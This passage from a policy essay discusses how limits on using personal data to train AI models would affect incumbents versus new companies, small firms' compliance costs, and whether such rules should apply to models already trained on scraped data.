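The earlier example of ten million photographs at a dollar each shows why. If a rule applies only to scraping, a new company pays $10 million for permission and a platform that already has the photographs pays nothing. If the rule also applies to photographs the platform collected for another purpose, both pay $10 million. The platform can afford it more easily, but it no longer gets the data free. Zuboff's ban and Sadowski's caps on what companies may hold would both work this way, since neither exempts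 data a company acquired early.

The objection is stronger when it is about fixed costs, because a small developer needs lawyers and records much as a large one does. The Council has asked the Commission to report on whether the burden on small and medium-sized firms is proportionate. Lawmakers could simplify paperwork for small firms but hold them to the same limits on training with people's data, because a photograph is just as private when a small company uses it.

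Existing models are the hardest case. If a strict rule applied only to future training, companies that had scraped freely for years could keep selling the models they had built and use them to generate training text for the next ones, while new competitors would have to follow the rule from the start. Applying the rule to existing models would remove that advantage, but it would mean deleting or retraining systems that more than a billion people use.
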